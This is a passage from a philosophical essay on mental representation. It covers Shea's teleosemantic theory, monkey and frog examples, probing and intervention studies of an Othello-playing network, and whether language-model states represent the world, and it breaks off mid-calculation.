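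Because recent learning and survival count in Shea's theory, it is easier to reconcile with Swampman than older versions of teleosemantics are. Swampman's inner states would have no content when he formed, but would start to acquire it as soon as his successes began to shape his behaviour or keep him alive.

Shea explains the rest of the theory with an imaginary wheeled device that moves along a line and stops at a charger. It has four inner states. The numbers here are invented. The device's speed in centimetres per second is a tenth of its distance from the charger.

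| Inner state | What it correlates with | Device at 40 cm, charger at 70 cm |
|---|---|---|
| r | The device's position | 40 |
| t | The charger's position | 70 |
| δ, which is t − r | The distance to the charger | 30 |
| a | The device's speed | 3 |

As the device approaches the charger, δ shrinks to zero and the device stops. If somebody moves the device to 90 cm, δ becomes −20 and the device comes back. Recharging has kept the device running, so reaching the charger is one of its task functions. If a fault makes r too high by 10, the device stops when r is 70, but it is at 60 cm and gets no power. We can explain the failure by saying that r misrepresented the device's position.

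But r also correlates with the activity of the device's sensors. And if a lamp stands at one end of the workbench, r correlates with the brightness of the light, which falls off along the line. Shea needs a reason to say that r represents position instead, and he gets it from two definitions:

- A state carries *exploitable correlational information* about a condition if, throughout some region, the state makes the condition more probable, or throughout it less probable, for a single underlying reason.
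- This information is *unmediated* and *explanatory* if it helps to explain how the system performs its task functions, and the explanation doesn't have to mention a further correlation between that condition and another one.

On Shea's theory, a state represents whatever it carries unmediated explanatory information about. The correlation between r and the sensors' activity can help explain how the device reaches the charger only if we add that this activity correlates with position. The same is true of the correlation between r and the brightness. The correlation between r and position needs no such addition, so r represents position.

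The explanation also has to show how the inner states work together as a procedure for achieving the task. Subtracting r from t is a sensible way to get a distance if r represents one position and t another. This requirement tends to give different states different contents, even when each carries some information about everything in the table.

On this theory, the strength of a correlation doesn't decide content. That is a great advantage over the statistical theories of face neurons, which couldn't rule out that the neurons represent the light entering the eye. Some indeterminacy remains, because the state t could represent where the charger is or where there is something worth reaching, and nothing in the device's history distinguishes the two. Shea accepts this and thinks we shouldn't expect more definite content from such a simple device.

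### What the monkeys' states represent

To apply the theory to the experiment, Shea simplifies the prefrontal activity to two components. One registers the rule. The other registers colour and motion together, and can be in any of four combinations of states.

| State | Content on Shea's theory |
|---|---|
| C1 | Colour will be rewarded |
| C2 | Motion will be rewarded |
| R1 or R2 | Most of the dots are red, or most are green |
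| R3 or R4 | Most of the motion is to the left, or most is to the right |

The choice depends on whether R1 or R2 is present when C1 occurs, and on whether R3 or R4 is present when C2 occurs. These correlations explain how a monkey obtains juice under both rules.

On a motion trial, R1 may occur without affecting the choice. Shea holds that it still represents colour then, rather than only carrying information about it, because the same state does affect the choice on colour trials and the monkey's success there depends on it. A state gets its content from its use in the performance we are explaining, which needn't include every occasion on which the state occurs.

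The requirement of use excludes some neurons that carry information about colour. Suppose a third monkey sees the same dots but learns only the motion rule. Colour may still affect its prefrontal neurons in the same way, so they would carry the same information. But the monkey's success in the task does not depend on that information, so the training does not give the neurons content about colour.

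Shea draws a similar conclusion about a register in the parietal cortex whose activity increases with the number of things an animal perceives, whether they are objects, tones or flashes of light. Shea thinks it simply represents number, and that another state registers what kind of thing is present. One could instead say that it represents the number of objects in some situations and the number of tones in others, but Shea's interpretation more easily explains how animals can compare a number of sounds with a number of objects.

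The monkeys' mistakes fit his account. When Mante and colleagues looked at incorrect choices on trials with the weakest relevant evidence, the motion or colour signal pointed towards the target the monkey wrongly chose, though less strongly than on correct trials. So the mistakes seem to have involved both false states and bad decisions based on true ones.

The fit is less good for colour. The colour direction in the analysis distinguishes colour evidence that favours one target from colour evidence that favours the other, rather than red from green. If the red target is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, these two distinctions differ, and the recorded signal suits "the colour favours this target" better than Shea's "most of the dots are red". His theory could allow either content, but choosing between them requires more detail about the processing than his simplified version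 includes.

### Could the pattern on the retina explain success equally well?

R3 correlates with activity in the monkey's early visual areas, a pattern on its retina, and leftward motion on the screen. Shea excludes the brain activity and the retinal pattern for the same reason that he excluded the device's sensors. They explain how the monkey obtains juice only if we add how they relate to the dots. He says the same about the frog, whose visual state may correlate better with a pattern on the retina than with a fly. The pattern helps to explain how the frog catches flies only because it correlates with flies.

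Shea also offers a test that can provide evidence of content. It asks which correlation would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger, and most damage it if it were weaker. Suppose that leftward and rightward motion are equally common, that the retinal pattern matches the motion on 95% of trials, that the inner state matches the pattern on 90%, and that under the motion rule the monkey always follows the inner state. The inner state then matches the motion on 86% of trials:

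(0.95 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.86

The state correlates better with the pattern, at 90%, than with the motion. But the monkey would succeed on 95% of trials if the state matched the pattern perfectly, and on all of them if it matched the motion perfectly. Making the state independent of either one would reduce success to 50%. Shea's test therefore favours the motion.

The result depends on the gap between the pattern and the motion. No change within the brain could raise success above 95%, because everything the brain learns about the dots arrives through the eyes. In this experiment the gap was probably very small, because the monkeys kept their eyes on a fixed point, and leftward motion on the screen would nearly always have produced the same direction of motion on the retina. If the match were perfect, improving either correlation would help equally, and the test would not separate the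 pattern from the motion. Shea calls the test fallible, so we would then have to settle the matter from his definition instead.

Someone who thinks that R3 represents the pattern can also object to the definition, because R3 correlates with the motion only by correlating with the pattern, which in turn correlates with the motion. Shea's explanation seems shorter because it treats these two links as one. A complete causal explanation would mention the retina, and in such an explanation the pattern explains the monkey's success as well as the motion does.

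The best reply is that the juice depended on how the dots moved, not on the pattern on the retina. Suppose the monkey wore goggles that reversed left and right. The usual pattern for leftward motion would now occur when the dots moved right, and a monkey that responded in the usual way would lose its juice. The pattern was useful only because it occurred with a certain motion, and this remains true however we count the links. So Shea is right to exclude the pattern, but mainly because the task function concerns something in the world. The information requirement does little to exclude it. Millikan excluded the pattern on the frog's retina in much the same way.

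It does more to stop content from moving too far in the other direction. The monkey's success depends even more directly on whether looking left will earn juice, and R3 carries information about that on motion trials. But under the colour rule, leftward motion doesn't predict which look will earn juice. To explain success under both rules, we need one state that represents the motion and another that represents the rule. This explanation doesn't apply to the imaginary monkey that learned only the motion rule. Its state could equally well represent "leftward motion" or "juice for looking left", and Shea would presumably accept the indeterminacy, as he does with the charger.

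### Starting from both ends

The candidates for R3 range from a pattern on the retina, through motion on the screen, to the prospect of juice. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez argues that teleosemantic theories generally face a range like this and have been wrong to look for a single point on it. Theories that start from properties an animal can detect face the input problem, because they assign contents too close to the sense organs. Theories that start from properties useful to the animal face the output problem, because they assign contents that are too rich, such as food that is unpoisoned and far from any predator.

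He illustrates this with an imaginary creature, Democritus, that grabs and eats anything orange and round. Most such things in its surroundings are peaches. Suppose it meets 100 of them, of which 90 are peaches worth 10 units each and 10 are other things that cost it 1 unit each. We can describe its inner detector in two ways:

- As a detector of orange, round things, it is right 100 times, with an average benefit of 8.9 units. The total is 890.
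- As a detector of peaches, it is right 90 times, with a benefit of 10 units, and wrong 10 times, at a cost of 1 unit. The total is again 890.

Natural selection depends on the total, which stays the same when we relabel some of the correct detections as false alarms. We therefore can't use selection to decide which description is right, and Martínez proves the general point with algebra.

Martínez pointed out in reply to Millikan that adding an information requirement to a theory based on usefulness doesn't rule out contents that are too rich. Shea's definition of exploitable information also seems to allow them. To exclude them, Shea relies on the fact that causal explanations don't normally list every absent danger. That is reasonable, but it means that ordinary standards of explanation determine the content.

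Martínez (2010), in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology*, had already recommended that we "start from both ends at the same time". His later paper turns this into a procedure:

1. Take the detectable and useful properties that occurred together often enough for selection to preserve the detector. For Democritus, these include being orange and round and being nutritious.
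2. Find what keeps them together in the creature's surroundings. Here it is the reproduction of peaches, since orange, nutritious things give rise to more of them.
3. Add all the other properties that the same process keeps together with these, such as having a certain kind of DNA.

The philosopher Richard Boyd calls such a group of properties, together with the process that maintains it, a homeostatic property cluster, and he identifies at least some natural kinds with these clusters. Democritus's state represents that the cluster is present, or in English, "there is a peach here". If somebody shows Democritus a cardboard orange, the state is false.

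The second step needs a restriction, because more than one process may keep the properties together. If the whole earth regulated itself as a single system, as the Gaia hypothesis holds, that system would keep peaches together with the planet's iron and nickel core, and the core would be part of the content. Martínez therefore chooses the most specialised process, the one that maintains the smallest set of properties.

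The proposal explains why the right content should lie between the two extremes. Colour and shape are a guide to nutrition because peaches have that colour and shape and are also nutritious. It is less clear that the procedure excludes the retina. If we start from a retinal pattern and nutritiousness, the things that keep them correlated include light and Democritus's own eyes as well as peach trees.

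Martínez's procedure fits the monkeys badly because no natural kind connects leftward motion with juice for looking left. The two went together because the experimenters chose to pair them, and only on some trials. Martínez offers his procedure only as a sufficient condition for the content of simple, innate states, so the monkeys aren't a counterexample. But the poor fit means that his theory can't replace Shea's for states that an animal acquires through arbitrary training.

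For the frog, the two theories give similar results. Shea thinks a content should help explain why the behaviour persisted and should also figure in a correlation that holds for a single reason. This counts against "small, dark and moving" and against arbitrary lists of species. He concludes that the frog's state represents something "flyish", and that it is indeterminate whether this means a fly or a nutritious flying object. His theory still favours usefulness in some cases. He accepts that Pietroski's kimu, if simple enough, represent the snorf-free direction, although they can't detect snorf.

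### Information, format and use

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) review what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean by "representation", without trying to find one correct theory. They distinguish four aspects: an inner state may carry information, the information may be useful for the system's goals, it may be in a usable format, and the system may actually use it.

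Researchers often call a format usable if a weighted sum of the neurons' activity can recover the information. The retina's output contains information about what objects are present, but the brain must process it a good deal before a weighted sum could recover their identity. Face neurons can therefore contribute by making more of the information about faces usable, even though they can't add to it.

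The review groups these aspects into three levels.

| Level | What counts as a representation | What the level leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any inner state that carries information | Error, and a reason to prefer one content over many others |
| 2 | A state whose information is useful or in a usable format | Whether the system ever uses it |
| 3 | A state that affects behaviour or later processing | States that will become useful only after more learning |

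On a motion trial, the colour signal in monkey A's prefrontal cortex is a representation at Levels 1 and 2. It qualifies at Level 2 because a weighted sum of activity recovered it and colour mattered on other trials. Whether it qualifies at Level 3 depends on the period we consider, because it had little effect on that trial's choice, but signals of the same kind did affect choices under the colour rule.

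The evidence for Level 3 is also weaker than it may look, because Mante and colleagues inferred the role of the signals from recordings, behaviour and an artificial network, not from changing the signals in the monkeys. Baker and colleagues give a better example from another task with moving dots. Researchers influenced monkeys' judgements of direction by intervening on area MT, a visual area that responds to motion. Such experiments are difficult in brains, where an intervention usually affects a whole region, and much easier in artificial networks.

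Baker and colleagues stress that the levels suit different kinds of research and that the higher ones aren't more correct. Someone who wants to control a robotic arm from brain activity may need only information in a usable format, whether or not the brain uses it. At a 2024 neuroscience conference, the team asked visitors to its poster which level they thought in and which they published in. Some researchers placed their thinking at a higher level than their publications, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was informal, but it suggests that some scientists have use in mind when their published evidence concerns only information or format.

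This is good advice about using the word "represent", because two scientists who disagree about whether the monkey "represented" colour on a motion trial may agree about everything that happened in its brain. But choosing a level doesn't settle what a state represents. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that showing a state in the frog's brain controls the snap doesn't establish whether its content is "frog food" or "small moving objects".

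They also point out that error at Level 2 depends on researchers' assumptions about the system's task. A face neuron that fires at an electrical socket is in error if its task is to find people, but not if its task is to find anything that looks like a face. Shea's task functions replace that assumption with facts about what the system evolved or learned to achieve. Researchers know those facts for the trained monkeys, because the experimenters decided what would earn juice, but they have to reconstruct them for the frog.

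## An Othello-playing network: what probes and interventions can justify

Changing a signal to see what it does is difficult in a monkey's brain but easy in an artificial network, where researchers can read every internal value and change any of them partway through a calculation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did this with a small network that they trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello.

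Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour. One move can change many squares, and a square can change colour several times in a game.

The network was an eight-layer transformer, the design behind most language models. Its vocabulary had 60 words, one for each square a player can play on, and nothing in its input indicated that A4 is next to B4. It assigned a probability to each possible next move based on the moves so far. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on championship games drawn from a collection of about 140,000.

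On new games, the version trained on random moves gave an illegal move as its top prediction 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

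### Reading the board from the activations

At each layer, the network turns each move in the list into 512 numbers, called activations. After the network has been trained, researchers train a separate classifier, called a probe, to read some property from these activations. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white, and tested them on activations they had not been trained on.

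A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can do more of the computation itself. The table gives each probe's error rate at the network layer where it did best.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
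| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probes might be powerful enough to work out the board themselves from traces of the moves. Results from the untrained network partly address this worry. Its activations also contain traces of the moves, but the same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong, so training evidently made the board much easier to read.

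In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as empty, "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player whose turn it is. These probes were up to 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75%.

Some algebra shows how both results can be true. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. Suppose a weighted sum, am + bt + c, were positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. For the two black cases, a + b + c and −a − b + c must both be positive, so their sum, 2c, must be positive. For the two white cases, a − b + c and −a + b + c must both be negative, but their sum is also 2c,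 so no such weights exist. A nonlinear probe can combine m and t to recover the colour, which is presumably how the original probes succeeded.

The mine/yours description also suits the network's task. A move is legal if it goes on an empty square at one end of a line of "yours" discs with a "mine" disc at the other end. This rule is the same for both players, whereas a rule in terms of black and white would need two versions.

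### Changing one square

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains the findings by analogy. Suppose you are playing Othello and something out of sight keeps calling out legal next moves. You then find two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board. You would naturally conclude that the caller is using the seeds to keep track of the game, but you would have much better evidence if you swapped one seed for the other kind and the calls changed to match the altered grid.

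Swapping the seed is an intervention, a deliberate change to an internal state that lets researchers observe what happens to the output. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the nonlinear probe read one chosen square differently, for example as black instead of white. They did this from the fourth layer onwards. Nanda and colleagues used a simpler method, which was to add a multiple of the linear probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer:

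new activations = old activations + α × direction

Both teams then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. For example, if eight moves were legal, they took the network's eight most probable moves. If only seven of those were legal, they counted two errors, one for the illegal move and one for the legal move left out. Each result in the table is an average over 1,000 cases.

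| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, removing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Because errors come in pairs, an average of 0.12 means at most 60 of the 1,000 cases contained any error. In the rest, the network's top predictions were exactly the legal moves for a board that the game had not produced.

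Late in the game, the network seems to use something besides its representation of the board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the linear probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the network's provisional predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were sometimes legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes read the board correctly, and this became more common as the game went on. A simpler method may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves. Edits to the board representation still worked in these late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use the board throughout the game.

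### What work since 2025 has added

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the investigation with seven language models, including versions of LLaMA and Qwen. They matched the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned similar features, so the original finding wasn't peculiar to one network.

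Some of the early probe scores have held up better than others. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's accuracy means little until we know how well a classifier could do without the network, a baseline Garg calls the floor. For Othello, Garg trained classifiers on simple summaries of the moves. The richest summary recorded whether anyone had played on a square, which player and how long ago, but ignored all the flips.

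| Property of each square | Floor, ignoring flips | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, black or white | 80% | 74% |
| Empty, mine or yours | 81% | 99% |

The linear probe for black and white scored below the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The probe for mine and yours closed about 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. That figure is better evidence than the raw score, because flips are the part of the game that a list of moves doesn't show directly. Garg adds that a summary that roughly estimated the flips would raise the floor.

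A successful edit also shows that the chosen direction affects the right part of the network, but not that it is exactly the direction the network uses. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on mixtures of Othello and games with altered rules. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the board in another almost as well as that game's own probe, even when the two probes' directions were only moderately similar.

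*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses where in the network the board is. Editing a single layer has some effect, but editing several works better. When Li and colleagues changed a square at one layer, the next layer could partly restore the original value because it still had access to the unedited activations for earlier moves. The paper compares the activations to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from. This arrangement doesn't fit well with a clean division between producer and consumer, like that between the dancing bee and its followers.

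*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further than the evidence. It takes the probes and edits to show that the network encodes enough information to reconstruct the board, and concludes that the network has a systematic understanding of Othello. The list of moves also contains that information, but nobody would say the list understands Othello. The edits and the linear format are the strongest evidence that the network represents the board.

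### Harding's three criteria

The Othello experiments used probes to test what information a state carries and edits to test how the system uses that state. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) connects probes with theories that explain content by information, and edits with theories that explain it by use. He reports a widespread view that neither kind of theory is complete on its own. Information works well for perception but poorly for abstract concepts such as democracy or addition. Use works better for abstract concepts but often doesn't settle which of several contents a state has. Chalmers thinks the Othello edits made a stronger case than the probes alone could.

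Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns similar ideas into tests. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property of the input if it meets three criteria:

1. **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
2. **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

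She regards these as building blocks that different theories can develop in their own ways, not as a complete definition.

Harding's test for information is whether researchers can train a probe that succeeds on new inputs. The reason is mathematical. The mutual information between a property Z and the activations h is the uncertainty about Z minus the uncertainty that remains once h is known:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

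A probe's average loss, which is higher when the probe gives the right answer less probability, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains about a square's state once the activations are known, apart from sampling error. Suppose a square is equally likely to be empty, mine or yours, so H(Z) is 1.58 bits. If a probe's average loss is 0.1 bits, the activations must carry at least 1.48 bits about that square. The Othello network easily passes this test.

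To test whether a network uses its information about a property, a researcher should make the activations less informative about that property, leave their other information intact, and see whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Harding calls this an ablate intervention. We don't know exactly how the later layers read the activations, so the edit should make every plausible probe less certain, not just one. In the Othello network, an ideal ablation would remove all information about one square, say E6. The network's predictions should then become less certain for moves that trap discs in a line through E6, but not for moves elsewhere on the board.

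The Othello edits instead replaced a true value with a definite false one, which Harding calls a modify intervention. This is in one way a harder test, since the network has to produce a particular new set of moves and not just perform worse. The results also partly meet her requirement to leave everything else alone. Legal moves depend on many squares, so an edit that had scrambled the rest of the board would have caused far more errors. Harding rightly warns that editing by small steps, as Li and colleagues did, can disturb other information, and she suggests penalising any change in the other probes' readings. But two different ways of editing gave almost the same result, so side effects are unlikely to explain it.

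To test for misrepresentation, Harding proposes a "correct" intervention. When the system makes a mistake, the researcher changes the activations so that the probes read the true value. If the output then improves in the expected way, the error was in the network, whose activations had misrepresented the property. Comparing the probe's reading with the real board can't establish this, because a mismatch could come from an error in the probe.

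The network trained on random games rarely fails, so it offers few chances to run this test. In Garg's sample, it predicted an illegal move at only 34 of 58,992 positions. The failure rate was higher, about 1.3%, after a player had been forced to pass. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so the network could have the wrong player as "mine", which would make every disc on its encoded board wrong. The championship network would provide many more cases because its error rate is much higher. If correcting its encoded board turned illegal predictions into legal ones, it would satisfy the third criterion without anyone deliberately creating the false state.

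Chalmers comments that the possibility of misrepresentation seems more like a condition any good theory of content must meet than something that determines a state's content. That seems right, because the correct intervention can show that a state was wrong about E6 only if we already have a reason to say it was about E6.

### What makes a state wrong

Suppose an image-recognition network has a direction in its activations that responds to horses and occasionally to a cow at night. If a researcher labels directions by what activates them, the label "horse or cow at night" fits every response. This is the disjunction problem, and more accurate probes won't solve it.

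A teleosemantic answer is to find out both what the direction does now and what training optimised it to do. If training strengthened the direction because responding to horses improved the network's output, then the direction's response to the cow is an error.

There are two difficulties with this. The first is that training scores only the network's final output, so it could produce components that each respond to a strange mixture of things, as long as later layers combined them well. Training does adjust every weight according to its effect on the score, so each component has a history of selection, but that history may not favour a simple content. The second difficulty resembles Fodor's objection to Dretske's learning period. If the training data contained no cows at night, training neither rewarded nor penalised the response to them.

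An alternative is to define error by bad predictions. On this view, the "horse" state misrepresents the cow if it leads the system to predict the wrong things, such as plain brown fur when the light comes on. If the system instead gave equal chances to brown fur and black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" might be the right description of the state. This proposal doesn't need a history of selection, and it also covers distinctions that have never mattered to survival, such as the one between a star and a comet.

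When an edit to the Othello network's inner state changes E6 from "yours" to "mine", the network's top predictions are nearly always the moves that would be legal if E6 were mine. Some of these moves are illegal in the actual game, so they are bad predictions, and the state that led to them counts as wrong. If the network had instead spread its probability over the moves that would be legal either way, we could say that the edited state meant "mine or yours".

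But a bad prediction doesn't show which part of the network went wrong. The encoded board might be right and a later layer might misapply the rules, just as some of the monkeys' mistakes seem to have been bad decisions based on true signals. A false board can also lead to a good prediction if the wrong square doesn't affect which moves are legal. Harding's correct intervention is useful because it tests one state at a time. The proposal also doesn't avoid functions altogether. The network outputs 60 numbers, and they are a prediction of the next move, rather than of something else, because training scored them against the next move.

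### Behaviour in more than one setting

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that probes and edits can tell us much about a system's mental states unless we also study its behaviour in many settings. They borrow a comparison from neuroscience, in which someone who examined an ostrich feather in isolation would never discover that birds fly, and could understand what feathers do only after watching birds use them.

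One of their worries is that researchers find the concepts they look for. Probing for black and white gave very different results from probing for mine and yours, so the choice of label matters. Here the researchers could settle on mine and yours because those probes were simpler and more accurate, editing along their directions worked, and the rules of Othello explain why the network would need that distinction. The choice is much harder for a property like truth, because "true" and "widely believed by experts" apply to most of the same sentences.

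Friedman and Duede's main worry is that a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because both guide what a person does. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent for the purposes of a trial without believing it. Acceptance in this sense varies with what is at stake, while belief is supposed to depend on evidence and stay the same across settings. They therefore recommend varying the context and observing what changes. For language models, this means varying the training, prompts, available tools and earlier conversation.

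Nothing is ever at stake for the Othello network, so the distinction between believing and accepting doesn't apply to it. This is a good reason not to say that it *believes* that E6 is black. The objection has less force against the weaker claim that the network represents the board. Researchers have already tested the network in changed settings, with a missing opening, impossible boards, late positions and altered rules. Behaviour alone is also limited evidence, because a network that used the board and one that used a shortcut could make the same predictions late in a game. Researchers needed probes at each layer to discover that this network may do both.

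### The board or the list of moves

If the encoded state is a representation, it could still be about the board or about the list of moves. The rules of Othello determine the state of every square from the moves. The state that the probe reads as "E6 is mine" therefore has at least two possible contents:

- On the board, the disc on E6 belongs to the player whose turn it is.
- The moves so far are ones that, under the rules, leave E6 with that player's colour.

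The two contents are either both true or both false in any correctly recorded game, so no correlation can support one over the other. Edits don't help either, because they make both contents false. Harding accepts that it may be genuinely indeterminate which of two properties a state represents when researchers can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other.

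The impossible boards do rule out one version of the second content, in which the activations as a whole represent which set of move lists the game belongs to, where each set contains the lists that lead to one board. No legal list leads to an impossible board, so the edited activations would represent nothing, and it would be hard to explain why the network still predicted the right moves. The network seems to combine information about separate squares, but each piece of information could still be about the move list.

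Theories that require a state to represent one of its causes have trouble explaining how the activations could represent the board. The moves produce both the current position and the list of moves that the network receives, but the position doesn't cause the list. Collier's storm and barometer are related in the same way. On Neander's theory, the activations would therefore have to represent something about the moves. Collier's theory requires only covariation, so it allows the activations to represent the board, but it also allows them to represent the list.

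Theories based on success do better, at least for the network trained on championship games. The players in those games chose each move by looking at a board. If someone had recorded one move wrongly, the network would from then on encode the position that follows from the faulty list, while the players responded to the real board. Its predictions would tend to get worse because of the mismatch. The encoded position was useful in training because it usually matched the board the players saw, and on a theory like Millikan's this is a reason to say that it represents that board.

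This argument doesn't work for the network trained on random games. A program generated those games by calculating which moves the rules allowed, without any discs or players. If that network's states are about a board, it is an abstract one, like the board in a chess problem printed in a newspaper. Unfortunately, this is also the network from which the probes read the position more accurately. Whether networks trained on ordinary text can represent the world that the text describes is a larger question.

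The claims in the table become stronger from top to bottom, and each needs its own evidence as well as the evidence for the claims above it.

| Claim about a state | Evidence it needs | Evidence from the Othello networks |
|---|---|---|
| A property is decodable from it | A simple probe succeeds on new inputs, and does much better than probes of an untrained network and classifiers that use only simple facts about the input | Strong for "mine" and "yours": 99% accuracy against a floor of 81% |
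| The network uses it | Changing that property and little else changes the output as expected, including on unfamiliar inputs | Strong: edits work even for impossible boards, although the network may also use a shortcut late in the game |
| It can be wrong | Correcting the state repairs some of the network's own mistakes, and training or the task provides a standard of error | Partial: edits produce false states and bad predictions, but the network's own mistakes are the better test |
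| It is about the distal thing | The distal thing and the input can come apart, and past success depended on the distal thing | Weak for the network trained on random games, and better for the one trained on championship games |

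## A language model trained on text: about the world or about words

The states of the Othello network could be about a board or about a list of moves. Language models raise the same question on a larger scale. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of France, and an inner state, P, leads it to output "Paris". France's government sits in Paris, so people believe that Paris is the capital and write that it is. Training on those sentences produced P. P therefore carries information about France, about people's beliefs and about which words tend to follow "the capital of France is". This is a distality problem in which the intermediate links are people and their writing.

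A thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller suggests that P can only be about the words. Two people on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and sends its own replies. The replies may look sensible, but the octopus has no way of connecting the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think a language model is in the same position.

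### Two conditions for reaching the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reject this conclusion for at least some models. The final version of their paper appeared in 2026. They take from teleosemantics two conditions that an inner state must meet to refer to something in the world:

1. The state carries information about that thing because of a causal connection with it, which may be indirect.
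2. A history of selection, which can include learning or training, gave the state the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think the condition about information is easy to meet. People's dealings with the world have shaped what they write, and even word order can reflect the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they have heard or read about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in such a chain of testimony.

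Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the difficulty that people often talk about things that are absent, past or fictional. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This would be a problem for a state that was supposed to signal nearby coconuts, but it is less of a problem for P, because people write that Paris is the capital of France wherever they are.

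The selection condition is much harder to meet, because training on text seems to give a model's states functions that concern only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), from the ultimate functions it may perform by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They argue that training can select for ultimate functions in two ways.

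### Fine-tuning and prediction

Developers usually pre-train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, then fine-tune it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the model to give answers that this network scores highly. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, uses the comparisons directly to make preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so.

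Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank a model's answers only by factual accuracy. Fine-tuning strengthens an inner state that carries information about France because carrying that information helps the model produce the answers the judges prefer. The state then has the function of carrying that information, and it keeps this function even if the model sometimes gets things wrong. The two authors argue from how the training works, using a toy example, and not from an experiment on a particular state.

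The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure and that models are already impressive without it, so it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether a model's states are about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that performing well and having content are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states with content.

The reply is fair, but their view has a strange consequence, which they accept. Suppose pre-training alone happened to give one model exactly the parameters that another model reached through fine-tuning. The two would respond identically to every question. Yet the states that owe their connection with the world to fine-tuning in one model would have no such connection in the other, which will trouble anyone who was troubled by Swampman.

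Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that, in limited domains, pre-training alone can be enough to make a model's states about the world. There are far more ways of describing the world than there are facts to describe. Suppose that a body of text gives the capitals of 200 countries in 50 different phrasings each. A model could store all 10,000 sentences, or it could store 200 pairs and 50 phrasings, which takes much less space. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that minimising errors in next-token prediction is mathematically equivalent to finding the most compact encoding of the text. They infer that training favours states that track whatever produced the text. But storing the text compactly doesn't by itself make the model's states about the world, because the 200 pairs could be pairs of words.

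Their main evidence is the Othello network, whose predictions changed to match an edited board. They also cite an experiment in which a language model saw a few colour words paired with numerical colour codes and had to supply codes for other words, which requires information about what the colours are like. They acknowledge that games are a special case, with fixed rules and a clear standard of success, and that ordinary text is much messier. Even the Othello evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the network whose board was easiest to read had learned from computer-generated games that nobody played on a board.

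### What the scores depended on

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) also applies teleosemantics to language models but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that the states of a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words appear together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs. On this view, P never represents a fact about France. We can test both positions by asking what training selected for.

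Take pre-training first. Suppose that "The capital of Australia is" continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time in the training text and with "Sydney" 30% of the time (the figures are invented). The usual penalty for each prediction is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that matches the proportions in the text has an average penalty of

−(0.7 × log₂ 0.7) − (0.3 × log₂ 0.3) = 0.88 bits

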